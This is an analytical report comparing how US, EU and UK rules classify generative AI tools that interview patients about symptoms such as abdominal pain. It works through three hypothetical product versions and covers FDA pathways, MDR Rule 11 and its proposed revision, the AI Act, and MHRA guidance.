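Version A's maker could try to copy UpDoc's design. The language model would turn the man's answers into a form, and a fixed formula would calculate his risk. Doctors already have such formulas, including the Alvarado score, which gives up to 10 points for signs of appendicitis. But 6 of those points depend on pressing on the patient's belly and on a blood test, which a text interview can't include. The man would get two points, one because his pain has moved and one because he has vomited. That is a low score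 for someone who may need surgery tonight. The score also covers only appendicitis, while his pain could have dozens of causes.

Innolitics lists open-ended diagnosis, and triage without fixed criteria for escalation, among the uses that fit UpDoc's category poorly and may need more clinical evidence or a De Novo request. That seems right for Versions A and B. Version B has the better chance of a successful De Novo request because its maker can offer special controls that rely on the physician, such as showing the transcript beside the draft and requiring an examination before signature. Version A's maker would have to persuade the FDA that testing, warnings and limits on use are enough when the patient is alone with the report. If the FDA is not persuaded, Version A stays in Class III and needs premarket approval.

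Industry and physicians have disagreed about whether these routes suit generative products. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. In principle, the De Novo route is flexible enough to cover a diagnostic interview tool, but nobody yet knows what evidence the FDA would require for one.

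### What a breakthrough designation means

Some companies advertise a breakthrough designation long before they have permission to sell a product. RecovryAI received the designation in March 2026. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given it to a few generative AI tools, including one from Modella AI that analyses pathology images and clinical data.

To qualify for the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, a device must offer the prospect of more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must also meet at least one other criterion, such as using breakthrough technology or having no approved alternative. The company then gets more frequent discussions with FDA staff, priority review and sometimes more flexibility in study design. This helps companies with a new kind of product, because much of their uncertainty is about what the FDA will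 accept.

The FDA grants breakthrough designation on a reasonable expectation of benefit, often from early data, so the designation does not show that the device works. The company must still obtain clearance, De Novo classification or premarket approval before it can market the device. The designation also does not determine the device's risk class. Version A's maker might get a designation by arguing that a burst appendix can kill, and then fail to show that its reports identify appendicitis reliably. A hospital that sees "FDA breakthrough" in a sales presentation should ask for the 510(k), De Novo or approval number.

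According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's TEMPO pilot also exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Acceptance into the pilot, like a breakthrough designation, does not mean the FDA has found the product safe and effective.

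### The two risk axes

The grid in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper divides risk more finely than the three device classes do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four steps on the grid's activity axis: non-directive information, information that directs action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis ranks the consequences of a wrong output from limited to severe.

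The agency's examples, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) presents them, make the grid easier to understand.

| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Directs action | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust basal insulin |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

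A maker cannot easily move its product down the activity axis by rewording the output. The FDA regards directiveness as a continuum, and an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an output can become more directive even without words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not help either. The sentence "Your symptoms fit a stomach bug, which usually passes in three days" contains no instruction, but most people would understand it as advice to stay at home.

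The agency also asks how to treat both false alarms and missed cases, since sending too many people to hospital costs money, frightens them and may lead them to ignore the tool. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 patients, the 190 false alarms would therefore count as a safety problem, as would the 5 missed cases.

### Where Versions A and B fall

Version A directs action, because it tells a particular person what he probably has and how quickly he needs care. A mistake about appendicitis can cause severe harm. Version A therefore belongs close to the FDA's chest pain example. It might rank higher, since the agency is considering whether outputs for patients carry more risk. It would move further along the activity axis if it could also order a prescription or cancel the man's appointment.

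Version B is harder to place. Its draft contains the same diagnosis and urgency as Version A's report, so the text is about equally directive. The step for action under a clinician's supervision does not fit, because Version B takes no action, and the four steps do not distinguish between directing a physician and directing a patient. Version B probably fits best in the same column as Version A but lower for consequences, because the physician can examine the man and reject the draft, which makes harm less likely.

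Version B's lower risk depends on what the physician does with the draft. If the physician signs it without reading it, Version B is in practice about as risky as Version A. The FDA asks whether tools for generalists carry different risks from tools for specialists. A family doctor, for example, may be less ready than a surgeon to overrule a confidently worded draft about an abdominal problem.

Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which considers the probability of harm and its severity. On this view, less oversight makes it more likely that a wrong output will cause harm. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose one tool acts alone and makes a serious error in one of every 10,000 cases, while another makes one in every 10 cases and a physician catches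 half of those errors. The supervised tool would harm far more people, yet it would rank lower on the activity axis. The grid may therefore be a sensible way to decide how much testing a product needs, but it is not a measure of how safe the product is once test results are available.

### What the paper leaves open

The paper does not explain how the grid corresponds to Classes I, II and III, and UpDoc shows why guessing would be unreliable. Advice to a patient on adjusting basal insulin is one of the agency's high-risk examples, but UpDoc gives such advice and reached the market in Class II with no clinical testing. This is not strictly inconsistent, because the grid is for generative functions and UpDoc's doses come from a fixed rule. Still, a high position on the grid evidently does not mean Class III for every product that does the same job.

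The agency suggests that the amount of evidence could grow with the risk. But Covington points out that the agency does not specify what it would expect in each part of the grid. The paper also covers testing, monitoring after release and voluntary files on foundation models, again as questions for discussion.

Binding answers could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. The same may happen here, and the first De Novo classification of a diagnostic interview tool could then settle more questions than the grid does.

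### Comments on the axes

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which commented in detail on the axes by the October 19 deadline, supports the basic idea but wants the grid to guide risk management and evidence without becoming "a de facto new classification system". Its legal point is strong. Under the statute, a device's class depends on which controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective, and a 510(k) depends on a predicate, but a position on the grid determines neither of these.

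The Chamber also thinks that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different fields of medicine. Version B supports this request, since two reasonable reviewers could place it differently. Without better criteria, a company could describe its product in whatever way gives it the lower position.

It also warns against sharp boundaries, where a small difference in how a product is described brings a much larger regulatory burden. Companies might then design products to avoid that burden rather than to address the risk. The rules for clinical decision support already create a similar incentive, because they give Version C's maker a reason to leave out a warning that could save a patient. Some boundaries are unavoidable, since a product either needs premarket review or does not, but the FDA could increase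 the evidence it requires gradually within each class.

The Chamber's most debatable argument is that the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier because patients use it. The Chamber contrasts software that raises information for discussion at a later visit with software that recommends an immediate change of medication. The contrast is fair, and the chatbot that Google tested in Boston was closer to the first kind, with doctors following the conversations. But the Chamber's test is whether adequate safeguards apply before an output influences a decision, taking into account who reviews the output and how urgent the matter is. Version A would still rank as high risk under that test, because it has no reviewer and deals with an urgent problem.

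There is less disagreement about the principle of matching oversight to risk, which the American Medical Association also supports in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*. Vaidya reports that health care providers' comments focused on making developers accountable.

Before the FDA resolves these questions, a maker can request its written feedback through a pre-submission that describes the intended use, the proposed class and the planned studies. For Version A, the most valuable question is whether the FDA would consider a De Novo request at all, because the answer affects how large a clinical study the company has to pay for.

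## Classification in the European Union

A US clearance has no legal effect in the European Union, so the maker of the abdominal pain tool has to classify it again there. The main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect on May 26, 2021. It has no equivalent of the US exemption for clinical decision support, which probably changes the result for Version C.

### When software is a medical device

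Under the MDR, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. The label, instructions, advertising and manufacturer's clinical evaluation help to establish that purpose. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wooden popsicle stick, which is a food accessory but becomes a medical device if it is sold for holding down a patient's tongue.

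MDCG 2019-11 gives the details for software. It is guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of national authorities and chaired by the Commission. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from it needs a good reason. Software qualifies as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, does more with data than store, transmit or search it, and does so for the benefit of individual patients. The June 2025 revision stresses that qualification depends only on the intended purpose, not on whether the software runs in the cloud, on a phone or inside another product. The revision also covers modular software. For example, the maker of Version A could keep an appointment booking module outside the MDR, as long as it clearly defines the boundary of the part that diagnoses.

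Qualification as a medical device also does not depend on whether a patient or a physician reads the output. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a device if it checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it only advises the prescriber. Congress had excluded much software of that kind from US device law a year earlier.

Versions A and B are therefore clearly devices. Version C is probably one too, because its model decides what to ask next and what to leave out of the summary, and its maker sells the summary to help physicians reach a diagnosis. A fixed web form that forwarded the man's answers word for word would only transmit information. The maker could argue that Version C only does clerical work, and the argument would be stronger if every patient got the same questions.

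General-purpose chatbots are mostly outside the MDR for the same reason as in the United States.

### How wording moves a chatbot into the MDR

In November 2026, Marsfeldt and colleagues published an analysis of a chatbot for people who have gone home after a stroke. The chatbot answers their health questions, collects questionnaires about their recovery and nudges them to follow medical advice.

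The group used a design method called questions, options and criteria (QOC). Two researchers in human-computer interaction wrote ten questions that a designer must answer, such as how directly a reply may guide the patient, based on their work on a stroke chatbot in the Czech Republic. They listed possible answers to each question and assessed them against the MDR, EU data protection law and the AI Act. Four legal scholars then reviewed the assessments independently. The group repeated this three times until everyone agreed, and a stroke clinician checked the results. The findings are therefore careful legal opinion, but no regulator or notified body took part. The group warns against using them as a compliance blueprint.

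One of the ten questions is what role the chatbot plays. The group describes four.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health assistant | Displays or passes on existing information | Reads out a medication time from the record | Not a device |
| Health educator | Explains general medical knowledge | "What is aphasia?" | Usually not a device |
| Health coach | Encourages healthy behaviour in general terms | "Avoid smoking" | Not a device, unless it is meant to help manage a disease |
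| Clinical expert | Applies medical knowledge to this patient | "Can I drink wine while on my stroke medication?" | Device, generally Class IIa or higher |

A chatbot with several roles is usually classified by its riskiest one. According to the group, the role depends on what the software does and not on its branding, so a product marketed as an "AI doctor" may still be an educator. This seems to give marketing too little weight. Under the MDR, advertising is part of the evidence of intended purpose, and a company that sells a "doctor" will have trouble arguing that its product is only meant to educate.

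The group also gives pairs of replies that differ only slightly.

| Less likely to make the chatbot a device | More likely to make it a device | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Facial drooping and arm weakness may indicate a stroke" | If you have these signs, "you may be having a stroke and should seek emergency care" | The reply applies to the user and recommends an action |
| "According to your medical record you are supposed to take anticoagulants at noon" | "No, you are supposed to take that at noon" | The reply corrects the patient's treatment |
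| "Taking a daily walk can improve overall well-being", offered to the public | The same sentence, offered to stroke survivors to help them move again | The audience and the purpose |

The first pair is not very convincing on its own, because the advice on the right could appear on a waiting-room poster. The group accepts that telling people to see a clinician is not a medical purpose. Software does have a medical purpose if it systematically assesses what a user has reported and chooses advice to fit, as Version A does. In Version C, a warning about severe pain would be triage if it were based on the man's own answers, but not if it were a fixed notice.

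The sentence is the same in both halves of the last pair, which suggests that changing the wording may not be enough to take a product out of the MDR. Personal detail does not settle the classification either, since a chatbot can read out a patient's own record and remain an assistant.

In this analysis, asking follow-up questions does not usually make a chatbot a medical device. For example, a chatbot may ask whether a user is travelling abroad and then suggest packing a copy of the prescription. Using the replies to guide diagnosis does make it a device, and the abdominal pain tool asks questions only for that purpose.

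A single reply outside a chatbot's stated role does not change whether it qualifies as a medical device, but repeated ones can lead the authorities to reassess it. No one has specified how frequent such replies must be to prompt a reassessment. Version C could be reassessed if unintended diagnoses repeatedly appear in its summaries.

### Rule 11, clause by clause

The MDR has 22 classification rules, and Rule 11 usually decides the class of software. Under its opening clause, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, thinks the rule could further undermine Europe's capacity for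 innovation.

A separate clause also puts software that monitors physiological processes in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. The clause would cover the abdominal pain tool if it tracked a patient's heart rate overnight, but it would not cover a typed interview. All other software is in Class I.

The boundary between Class I and Class IIa matters most to a small company because a Class I maker certifies its own product, while the maker of anything higher needs a notified body. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that there were 51 notified bodies for the MDR in December 2025 and describes unpredictable certification times as a continuing problem.

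A strict reading of Rule 11 would put much software in Class III, because almost any wrong medical decision can, in rare cases, cause death. The MDCG guidance avoids this with a table adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The table classifies software by how critical the patient's situation is and how much the software contributes to the decision.

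| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software "drives" management if, for example, it aids a diagnosis or sorts patients by urgency. It "informs" management if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering action in the near term. Examples from Marsfeldt and colleagues show how much this distinction can matter. Software that lists recommended cancer treatments based on a patient's history is in Class IIa, while software that analyses images for treatment decisions in acute stroke is in Class III. Both conditions can be fatal, but clinicians have time to consider the list of cancer treatments before acting.

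Version A belongs in the left-hand column, because it names a likely illness and the man acts on it that evening. Appendicitis is at least a serious situation, which gives Class IIb. But some adults with new abdominal pain have a leaking aortic aneurysm, which can kill them within hours. If the notified body regards the situation as critical, Version A is in Class III. The maker can't easily avoid this by excluding aneurysms from the intended purpose, because patients can't tell beforehand whether an aneurysm is causing their pain.

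Version B aids a physician's diagnosis, so it drives clinical management. The table would allow Class IIa if appendicitis counts only as serious. Rule 11's own wording on surgery points to Class IIb, since a physician who trusts a wrong draft might send a healthy person for an operation. Marsfeldt and colleagues conclude that physician review can keep software from rising to a higher class, but that Class IIa is still the lowest class for software that supports diagnosis or treatment.

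Version C is in Class IIa because it informs clinical decisions, unless the notified body thinks that its choice of questions steers the diagnosis. Adding a personal warning could raise the class, because the tool would then sort patients by urgency. The maker still has less reason to omit the warning in Europe than in the United States, because Version C is probably a medical device in Europe either way.

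Rule 22 puts therapeutic devices in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. An example is a defibrillator that gives a shock only if it detects a heart rhythm that needs one. According to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), the rule already covers software that diagnoses critical mental illness and provides cognitive behavioural therapy for it. Rule 22 does not affect the three versions because none of them treats patients. It could apply if the maker added a therapy programme for irritable bowel syndrome that adjusted itself according to the tool's diagnosis.

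If Version A were placed in Class III, it would be one of very few software products in that class. In April 2026, COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health software, found only three Class III software products in EUDAMED, the EU device database. All three program implanted nerve stimulators and are in Class III because of the implant, not Rule 11. Class III devices generally require a clinical investigation, which is more demanding than the clinical evaluation that every device needs.

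### The certified chatbot Prof. Valmed

Marsfeldt and colleagues describe Prof. Valmed as the first chatbot certified in Class IIb to support diagnosis and treatment decisions. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in a controlled collection of documents and a language model helps to match or summarise them. Reviewers can trace an answer to its source, but the maker must still show that the software finds the right passage.

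The group knew of no certified chatbot that relies purely on a generative model. Earlier research it cites found that none of 1,055 customised generative health chatbots had approval from European, US or Australian regulators as of September 2024, although 59% presented themselves as some kind of medical expert.

Prof. Valmed is a more useful precedent for Version B's maker than for Version A's. It shows that a tool built on a language model can be certified in Class IIb, and Version B could use retrieval in the same way. But retrieval only makes the medical knowledge traceable. It cannot confirm that the man's pain has moved to the lower right, which the tool may never ask him about. A notified body would have to assess the questioning separately, and Prof. Valmed provides little guidance on how to do that.

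A maker could also replace the language model with a fixed decision tree. The MDR class would stay the same, because it depends on purpose and risk, but the maker could write and check every reply in advance. A purely rule-based tool would also fall outside the AI Act, according to Marsfeldt and colleagues. It would be less flexible, however, because someone has to anticipate all the ways people describe a symptom such as a stomach ache.

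### The Commission's rewrite of Rule 11

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed amending the MDR. Its evaluation had found that the regulation made devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost. The proposal includes a new Rule 11. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match software classes better to clinical risk and avoid classifying software too high.

The new rule opens by placing medical software in Class I, and then lists exceptions:

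- Class III, if the output is for a disease or condition in a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb, if it is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or if it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa, if it is for a non-serious situation, drives management in a serious one, or informs management in a critical or serious one.

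COCIR concludes that Class I "appears not possible" for medical software under this rule, although some people expect most software to fall there because the rule starts with Class I. COCIR argues that the exceptions cover critical, serious and non-serious situations, so it is difficult to see what remains. The exceptions also overlap, and under the MDR's general rules the highest applicable class applies. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association, also calls for the revision to prevent systematic up-classification.

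COCIR's reading follows the words closely, but if every product for a critical situation is in Class III, the clauses about driving or informing management in a critical situation have no effect. Lawyers usually try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The Commission more likely meant the first part of each exception to cover software that treats or diagnoses. On that reading, the new rule matches the table in the current guidance, except that software that only drives or informs management in a non-serious situation moves from Class IIa to Class I.

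That would be a real change for a hay fever app, but it would not affect most medical software. Both predictions therefore seem exaggerated, although COCIR is right that the text should not need this much interpretation.

Its other objections hold up on either reading. The line between driving and informing is vague and depends largely on how the maker describes the product. The "risk of causing" death or deterioration is also unclear, because it could refer to the output, the disease or the circumstances in which someone uses the software. In the abdominal pain example, 950 of the invented group of 1,000 adults do not have appendicitis, and most of them will recover whatever the report advises. Classifying the tool means deciding whether the relevant situation is that of the typical patient or that of the few in danger. The 50 adults with appendicitis are too many to count as the remote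 possibilities that COCIR worries will push software into higher classes.

### Clinician oversight as the test

COCIR proposes to replace the distinction between driving and informing with whether a health care professional oversees the output. Software for non-serious situations would be in Class I. Software for serious or critical situations would be in Class IIa with professional oversight. Without it, software would be in Class IIb for serious situations and Class III for critical ones. COCIR would prefer to have no Class III for independent software, which would put unsupervised tools for critical situations in Class IIb as well.

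| Version | Current Rule 11 | Commission's text, read like the guidance | Commission's text, read literally | COCIR's main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | IIb or III | IIb or III | IIb or III | IIb or III |
| B | Probably IIb | IIa or IIb | IIb or III | IIa |
| C | Probably IIa | Probably IIa | IIb or III | IIa |

The dispute hardly affects Version A, but it could decide how much scrutiny Version B gets.

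Physician oversight is a sensible criterion because it is easier to check than whether a sentence informs or drives clinical management. An inspector can check whether a physician sees the draft before anyone acts on it and whether the physician can reject it. COCIR also says the oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective".

However, its definition includes a professional who is "on the loop", who does not confirm each output but monitors the product's performance over time, for example on a dashboard. If Version A's maker hired a physician to do this, the tool might drop from Class III to Class IIa, even though no professional would check the report given to the man with appendicitis. The dashboard may later show that the tool missed too many cases, but that would be too late to help him. The proposal would be much safer if it lowered a tool's class only when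 a professional reviews each output before anyone acts on it.

The size of the reduction is also debatable. COCIR would put software that helps professionals detect strokes on magnetic resonance images in Class IIa, whereas image analysis for acute stroke treatment is currently an example of Class III. COCIR reasons that a professional will catch many errors before they cause harm. How many errors professionals catch depends on automation bias, which the classification does not reflect. COCIR's members also sell largely to hospitals, where a professional is nearly always present, so they would benefit from this test more than companies that sell to patients.

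The same approach would affect products like the insulin app UpDoc. COCIR places software that calculates insulin doses for patients in Class IIb, or in Class IIa if a professional oversees it.

### Where Parliament and the Council stood in December 2026

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must each adopt a position and then agree on a common text.

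In June 2026 the Council was not yet close to agreeing on a position. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that member states broadly welcomed the proposal, but that several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. The Council adopted its position, called a general approach, on December 8, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*.

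Parliament's public health committee had voted five days earlier. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. As of June, the full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027.

The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, said on the day of the committee vote that reducing independent testing and granting exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from such tests, so the association, like COCIR, has a clear interest in the outcome.

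The current Rule 11 applies until the new text takes effect. The maker of a new tool would be unwise to wait for a lower class that may not arrive. Devices certified under the previous directives can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 if they meet certain conditions, but the abdominal pain tool is new and does not qualify for this extension.

### How a medical device becomes high-risk AI

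The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if one of the product laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which include the MDR, covers it and requires an outside body to assess it. The MDR requires a notified body to assess medical software in Class IIa or above, so such software is high-risk if it uses AI. All three versions of the tool would therefore be high-risk.

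Rule 11 therefore also affects a maker's duties under the AI Act. If a revision moved a product into Class I, its maker would no longer need a notified body or have to meet most of the Act's high-risk duties.

A Class I product can still be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients. Using Version B to decide who is seen first in a hospital's emergency department would probably count as such a use. Bitkom wants lawmakers to stop medical devices from being classed as high-risk under Annex III, because a reform that removes them from one part of the Act could otherwise leave them covered by another.

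The duties fall mainly on the maker, which the Act calls the provider:

| Duty | What it could mean for the abdominal pain tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable errors, such as a false statement about where the pain is, and reduce them |
| Data governance | Check whether the data represent the patients, and look for bias |
| Documentation and logging | Record how the system works, and keep logs that allow someone to reconstruct an interview |
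| Accuracy and cybersecurity | State how accurate the tool is and protect it from manipulation |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that a person can understand, override or stop it |

Much of this repeats what the MDR already requires, and the notified body examines both sets of requirements in one assessment. The requirements on data and human oversight go further. Under the Act, a person overseeing the system must be able to keep automation bias in mind, among other things, which suits Version B well. What the maker of Version A should do is less clear, because only the patient is available to oversee the report.

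The Act helps makers a little with data governance by requiring suppliers of foundation models to give technical documentation to the companies that build on them. Makers learn more from this documentation than they otherwise would, but it does not give them access to the data.

A hospital that uses a high-risk system must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs. A patient who uses Version A at home has none of these duties. COCIR argues for this reason that unsupervised tools should be in a higher class, and its argument on this point is hard to fault.

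### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would move the MDR from Section A of Annex I of the AI Act to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the Commission would instead write AI requirements into the rules for devices. Bitkom supports the move because it would reduce duplication. Several member states supported it in June, although some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for devices.

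The opposing view is that the device rules meant to replace the existing high-risk duties do not yet exist. Moving the MDR before those rules take effect would leave a gap. This seems a better objection than the general complaint about deregulation, because it would apply even if the two sets of duties overlapped almost completely.

In separate negotiations, Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 on amendments to the AI Act. The agreement kept medical devices fully within the Act, in Section A of Annex I. The argument continued because the reform of the MDR contains its own amendment to that annex, and the TÜV-Verband was still warning about exemptions from the AI Act in December.

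The May agreement also postponed the high-risk duties. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they move from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For the uses listed in Annex III, they move from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The agreement does not change the law until the amending regulation is in force, so a maker should check these dates against the consolidated text of Article 113 before relying on the extra time. If Version B is also an emergency triage system, its maker should plan for the Annex III date, which is earlier.

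The postponement does not cover the simpler duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system, which has applied since August 2, 2026. It also does not delay any requirement under the MDR, so Version A's maker still needs a certificate from a notified body before patients in Europe can use the tool.

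## Classification in the United Kingdom, South Korea and China

Version A's maker could also use its EU certificate in Great Britain. *MHRA Publishes Draft Statutory Instrument for Future Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (Hill, 2026) explains that Great Britain will accept devices with the EU's CE mark until June 2028 or June 2030, depending on the device. The regulator has also consulted on accepting them permanently. Great Britain's own rules are older and put the tool in a lower class. South Korea would probably require approval before sale, while China might not treat Version A as a medical device.

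### Great Britain's rules for software

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply in England, Scotland and Wales, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026) notes that the 2002 regulations still rely heavily on the EU's old device directives.

In the UK, as in the EU, software is a medical device if its intended purpose is medical. The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) applies this to chatbots. General-purpose models are unlikely to be devices if their developers make no medical claims, but models developed, adapted or directed for medical purposes are likely to be.

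In July 2026, the MHRA went into more detail in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), its guidance on software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. The guidance contains nine examples, including these five.

| What the software does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| Produces the same summary, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
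| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Offers optional "insights" with possible diagnoses, next to a disclaimer | Yes |
| Decides which follow-up tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician | Yes |

The products in the first two rows work identically, so marketing alone can make a note-writing tool a medical device. The MHRA does not accept a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations.

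Great Britain has no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11. Under Rule 10 of the old EU directive, software that allows "direct diagnosis" is in Class IIa and needs certification from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. Under Rule 12, devices that no other rule covers are in Class I, and their makers certify them themselves. The MHRA considers a diagnosis direct if the software makes it alone or provides decisive information for it, or if the maker claims that the software does or supports a clinician's diagnostic work. For products that lay people use, an indicative diagnosis may also count as direct.

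Version A gives the man a probable diagnosis, so it is almost certainly in Class IIa. The seriousness of his illness hardly matters, because Rule 10 reserves Class IIb for a few products, such as those that monitor breathing or heart function where a change could mean immediate danger, and a typed interview does not monitor either. The risk of missing an aortic aneurysm could put Version A in Class III in the EU, but it makes no difference to its class in Great Britain.

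Version B is probably in Class IIa too. The MHRA's examples of decisive information include software that estimates the probability of a disease from a clinical conversation, if its maker intends clinicians to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. Version B's maker could argue that a ranked list with the transcript beside it is only background for the physician's own thinking. It would have a strong incentive to argue this, because no independent body would check a Class I product before sale.

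Version C looks like the summary in the first row of the table, except that it chooses the interview questions itself. In all of the MHRA's examples, a clinician has talked to the patient and chosen the questions. Version C would still add nothing beyond what came up in the conversation, which is one of the MHRA's conditions for a summary that is not a device. But if the maker tells hospitals that the interview helps physicians reach a diagnosis, that is a medical claim. Version C is probably a Class I device, unless the maker sells it strictly as a way to save paperwork.

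### What the AI Airlock learned

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the agency and companies try out the current rules on real AI products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants. The companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, so the figures deserve some caution.

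The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives figures for TORTUS, a tool that writes clinical notes from consultations and that its maker has declared to be Class I. Without active guardrails, about 39% of notes from real consultations contained output outside the product's intended purpose, compared with 20% with guardrails. Such output can be medically sound, such as a sensible diagnosis that nobody in the consultation had mentioned.

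These figures are a problem for Version C, whose maker promises summaries without diagnoses. In its July guidance, the MHRA says that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, but it also expects makers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose. A maker whose summaries went out of scope one time in five would have trouble showing that it had met this expectation.

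TORTUS's maker tested two safeguards in a simulation and then on real consultations. The first removes hallucinated content and worked consistently in both. The second blocks attempts to manipulate the model through its input. It greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the simulation but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians were not trying to trick the software. The second safeguard therefore probably contributed little to the improvement from 39% to 20%. Version A's maker could make the same mistake by testing mainly against hostile users, even though the man with appendicitis is more likely to confuse the tool by writing "stomach".

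The programme also found that human review may weaken as a product gets better. TORTUS reached a precision score of 0.989 in real use, and participants expected clinicians to check its notes less carefully as they came to trust it. The MHRA now regards human oversight as something that makers should monitor over a product's life, not as a fixed safety control.

Participants in a February 2026 workshop discussed what counts as a medical device. Their views, published in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, are not agency policy. They thought a chatbot that said "You have this disease" was likely to be a device, but one that said "You may have this disease" was not, because it left the decision to the user. This distinction would not help Version A much, since "You may have appendicitis" is an indicative diagnosis, which may be enough under the MHRA's guidance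 to make software for lay users a device. According to the MHRA, the participants themselves relied much more on function and context than on wording when they assessed concrete products.

One of those products was Nu, a health coach that the digital clinic Numan offers as a wellness tool. Numan wanted to add explanations of users' blood test results. Participants found it unclear whether telling someone that they are anaemic, rather than low in iron, is direct diagnosis. They also noticed that features that each carry little risk can together make a product a medical device. For Nu, these features were clinician-reviewed blood results, long-term memory and advice tailored to a condition. A maker that reviews each new feature separately could therefore miss the point at which its product becomes a device.

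Participants also worried that strict guardrails would drive people to general chatbots that have none. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, which would also keep them from competing with regulated tools.

### The planned reform

On May 8, 2026, the MHRA published draft regulations to replace much of the old framework. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) gave expected dates of December 2026 for adoption and June 2027 for entry into force, subject to Parliament. General medical devices would then have a three-year transition, according to DAC Beachcroft.

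The UK's draft medical device regulations follow the EU's MDR in many respects but not on software. They place software under the general rules for active devices, without a separate rule like the MDR's Rule 11 (Abreo, 2026, *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations*). Latham & Watkins conclude that most medical software would stay in Class I.

HSJ (2026), a British health service journal, reported that critics called the draft "a disgrace". Under the draft, software that diagnoses a condition could face more scrutiny than software that treats one. A company could then certify its own chatbot for people with severe mental illness in Class I, the same class as a walking stick. The criticism seems fair, although the draft would mostly preserve this gap rather than create it, because Rule 12 already puts devices that no other rule covers in Class I. Version A diagnoses, so it would probably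 still need an approved body. If its maker added a therapy programme for irritable bowel syndrome, the programme might not need one.

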